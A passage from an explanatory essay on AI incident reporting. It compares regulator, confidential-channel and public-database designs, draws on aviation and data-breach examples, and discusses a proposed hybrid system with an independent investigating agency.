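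Wei and Heim compare reporting systems on seven dimensions, which are the rows of the table below. The entries describe typical versions of three designs, and real systems vary.

| Dimension | Regulator | Confidential channel | Public database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Accountability for harm | Learning how to prevent harm | Learning and public awareness |
| Who reports to whom | Companies to a government agency | Employees to a neutral body | Anyone to a private organisation |
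| Type of incident (safety, rights or security) | Whatever the law covers | Mostly safety | Often a mixture |
| How far the risk developed | Mostly serious harm | Near misses as well as harm | Alleged harm, and often near misses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Usually known to the agency | Removed before anyone shares the report | Varies |
| What happens afterwards | Audits, orders or penalties | Warnings and lessons for the industry | Publication |

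A **regulator** can demand reports that companies would rather not make. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the main American database of problems with medicines and medical devices come from manufacturers that are required to submit them. Another study found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average after states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general.

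A company that reports its own incidents is handing over evidence against itself, so it has good reason to report as little as the law allows. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting rules, and companies then stayed silent even when the thieves had also stolen the key. States that closed this loophole saw a 13% fall in complaints about data breaches. A regulator that asks only about serious harm will also hear about few near misses. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody.

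Mandatory reporting can help protect an engineer from ridicule, because she can say she is following the rules, whatever she thinks the incident means. It does much less to ease fear of legal consequences. A promise that a report isn't an admission of guilt helps, but the regulator can still open an investigation.

A confidential channel deals with both fears much better. The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who has made a mistake can report it to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the details that identify people, and the FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

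NASA's reporting scheme for aviation is hard to copy. American railways tried a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be much keener, since they compete fiercely and guard technical information. Labour unions also help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

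Keeping reporters anonymous may also be harder in AI than in aviation, though this is an inference. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft, so a report can keep its technical details without revealing who wrote it. If only five people tested an unreleased AI model, a description of its behaviour might identify the one who reported it, and removing the description would remove the evidence.

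A **public database** doesn't need anyone's permission, and anyone can check its sources. But its editors can't see a company's logs, so they can rarely determine the cause of an incident. Wei and Heim find that these databases also lack support from industry and government. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

A database can let people report anonymously, which protects them from some ridicule, but its editors may then have no way to ask them questions. A database also can't protect an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement. Its final step is publication, which the witnesses in Texas wanted to avoid.

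### Using all of them

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a hybrid reporting system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other people and groups could report voluntarily under clear guidelines, and members of the public and journalists would have their own simple channel. All three kinds of report would include the same minimum information. An independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents and recommend changes.

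The best argument for a hybrid is that different people see different parts of the same event. Wei and Heim give the example of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States. By one estimate, about 91% of these collisions are reported to the authorities. Most reports come through a single system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7% filed by others.

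But the channels can undermine one another. Wei and Heim cite evidence that people become more afraid to report a problem inside their own organisation when the law requires the organisation to pass on their names. If an engineer's confidential report can lead to a fine for her employer, she may stop reporting. Learning and accountability probably need separate bodies with a firm barrier between them, but that barrier would make it harder to notice when two reports describe the same event. Blue Book's numbering suggests a partial solution, since the bodies could share an incident number and a date without sharing names.

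CSET's proposal resembles the American National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't regulate anyone. Companies are more willing to take part in the board's investigations because they get access to information about the accident. Independent investigators of AI incidents would also need the power to secure a company's logs quickly, before the company deleted them under its normal rules.

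Such an agency would sometimes reach conclusions from evidence it couldn't publish, such as private conversations or details of a security weakness. Blue Book had this problem with sightings of the U-2, and falsely attributed some of them to ice crystals. The agency should instead have a label for these cases, such as "explained, evidence withheld", and say who has seen the evidence and why nobody else can. This might not have worked for the U-2, because even admitting that there was a secret could have helped the Soviet Union. An AI company's secrets are rarely that sensitive, so investigators would seldom have a good reason to give a false explanation.
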